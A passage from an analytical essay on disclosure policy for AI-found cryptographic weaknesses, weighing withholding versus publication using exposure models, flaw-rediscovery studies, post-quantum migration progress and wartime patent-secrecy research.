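The most serious omission is data that an adversary records now and reads later. In the case with *R* = 190 and a warning, the table shows no exposure because everyone has migrated long before the attack is ready. But an eavesdropper who recorded a health record in month 0 could still read it in month 196, because no later repair can protect a copy that has already been made. If the record needs protection for 25 years, that is almost nine years too early.

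This matters most for quantum attacks. If building a suitable machine takes 60 months and migration takes 36, the model gives no exposure even after full publication. All the harm then comes from recorded messages and from systems whose owners fail to migrate on time.

The model also treats migration as happening all at once. If defenders replace an equal share of systems each month, the average exposure per system is 12.5 months with full publication and about 10.9 months with a warning. Withholding then reduces exposure by about 1.6 months instead of two.

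Policy can also change *M* and *R*. A warning may shorten *R* by attracting researchers. Google's warning in March did so, and an outsider matched its circuits in only about two months. A vague warning may lengthen *M*, because managers are reluctant to pay for repairs they do not understand. If full publication persuaded everyone to migrate in 33 months instead of 36, exposure would be 27 months, one month less than if the method were withheld. However, hurried migration can introduce new faults.

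### How often people find the same flaw

Studies of software flaws give some idea of *R* before AI agents joined the search. In *Taking Stock* (2017), Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined more than 4,300 flaws, mostly in web browsers and phone software. They estimated that separate people find 15 to 20 per cent of such flaws at least twice within a year. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research organisation RAND reached a lower figure the same year in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*. They studied a private collection of more than 200 flaws with working attack programs, and estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7 per cent of such a collection in a year.

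The gap probably reflects what each pair of samples contained. Many people were searching the browsers for flaws and reporting them for rewards, while the owners of the RAND collection had kept flaws that others had not noticed.

If these rates stayed constant, between 57 and 86 per cent of withheld flaws would still be unknown to others after 30 months, when a warning removes all exposure in the example above. This is good evidence for withholding details of ordinary flaws, at least for people willing to accept the remaining risk.

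The two studies are weaker evidence about cryptography in 2026, because finding a mathematical attack takes different skills from finding a programming mistake, and both studies describe people working without modern AI. Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in existing cryptography within a few months of each other. If many laboratories give similar models the same question, they may get the same answer at about the same time, and the older rates of independent rediscovery would be much too low. But each laboratory still has to choose which questions to ask, which could reduce the overlap.

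Withholding one method can mean withholding others. Gidney writes that secrets are contagious, because designers build quantum circuits from common parts such as adders and multipliers. To keep its elliptic-curve circuits secret, Google would also have had to suppress its 2025 paper on a different algorithm, which was useful for work unrelated to code-breaking.

### How far migration has gone

Migration times vary so much that a single value of *M* is misleading. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish in the first half of 2027. In March, Google set a target of 2029, and Reuters reports that Google and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, have since moved to speed up. According to *Is RSA broken?*, NIST's timetable discourages the older systems from 2030 and disallows them after 2035. NIST has now promised to shorten that timetable.

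Some of the easiest work is well advanced. Cloudflare reported that by late October 2025, more than half of the web traffic people sent through its network already used post-quantum key agreement. A few browser makers and large networks did most of this by changing default settings, so most users did not have to do anything. The public certificates that prove a website's identity still relied on RSA and elliptic curves at that time. Equipment with a signature method built into its hardware will take even longer to change.

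These differences affect how much a short delay helps. With *E* = 6 and *R* = 2 again, an organisation that can finish in seven months has one month of exposure after full publication, and none if the researcher gives a warning but withholds the method. An organisation that needs nine years has 102 months of exposure after full publication and 100 if the method is withheld. Two months of secrecy can fully protect the fastest organisations but hardly helps the slowest, which often have the most fragile equipment.

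### Secrecy during the Second World War

*The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (2019), by the economist Daniel Gross, examines how secrecy orders on about 11,000 American patent applications during the Second World War affected later research. Many of the applications covered radar, electronics and synthetic materials. The government lifted nearly all the orders when the war ended, so Gross could study what happened to the inventions during and after the secrecy.

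He found that the orders seem to have kept sensitive technology out of public view. They also reduced and delayed later inventions that built on the hidden ones, and made it harder for inventors to sell their work.

When researchers find an attack on a cipher, officials partly want follow-up research to slow, so that fewer people improve the attack. But defenders use the same research to learn how much worse an attack could become, and some of it leads to stronger ciphers. During the war, officials also had an enemy and an obvious time to end the controls. The NSA's current requests have no announced end date, so losses like those Gross measured could last longer.

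Gross's study is more useful as a warning that secrecy can do harm than as a measure of how much harm it would do in AI-assisted security research. A wartime inventor usually needed a factory to develop a radar part, whereas a mathematician can develop an attack with a computer. The inventors he studied also had no AI agents that could repeat each other's work in days.

### The case for a short delay

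The best argument for a short delay before publication is that a private warning to a few companies could protect a large share of web traffic within weeks, because browser makers, cloud companies and large networks control so much of the world's encryption. If checking takes ten weeks anyway, a 60-day wait may add almost no delay, because the researchers would not have been ready to publish sooner.

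A separate argument for briefly stopping the search itself is that a lab may not have secure places to keep the results when it first learns that its models can find serious weaknesses. A two-month pause would let it limit access, improve its defences against intruders and agree with the government on whom to warn. If theft were likely during those months, each discovery might help an adversary more than it helped anyone else.

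A delay with an end date and a list of tasks would suit this case. The reported pause had no public end date or task list. Deadlines make coordinated disclosure work partly because they prevent a slow repair from keeping a flaw secret permanently. The companies that would have to obey the new rules naturally dislike them, but Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, found independent experts who also think research controls would harm national security.

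The argument about web traffic supports delaying publication more than pausing research. Browser makers benefit from learning about a flaw before attackers do, which requires someone to look for it. Only the risk of theft is a reason to stop looking, and a lab can reduce that risk by securing its computers before resuming the work. Meanwhile, a foreign team or someone in Lu's position, with public software and enough rented GPUs, can continue during the pause.
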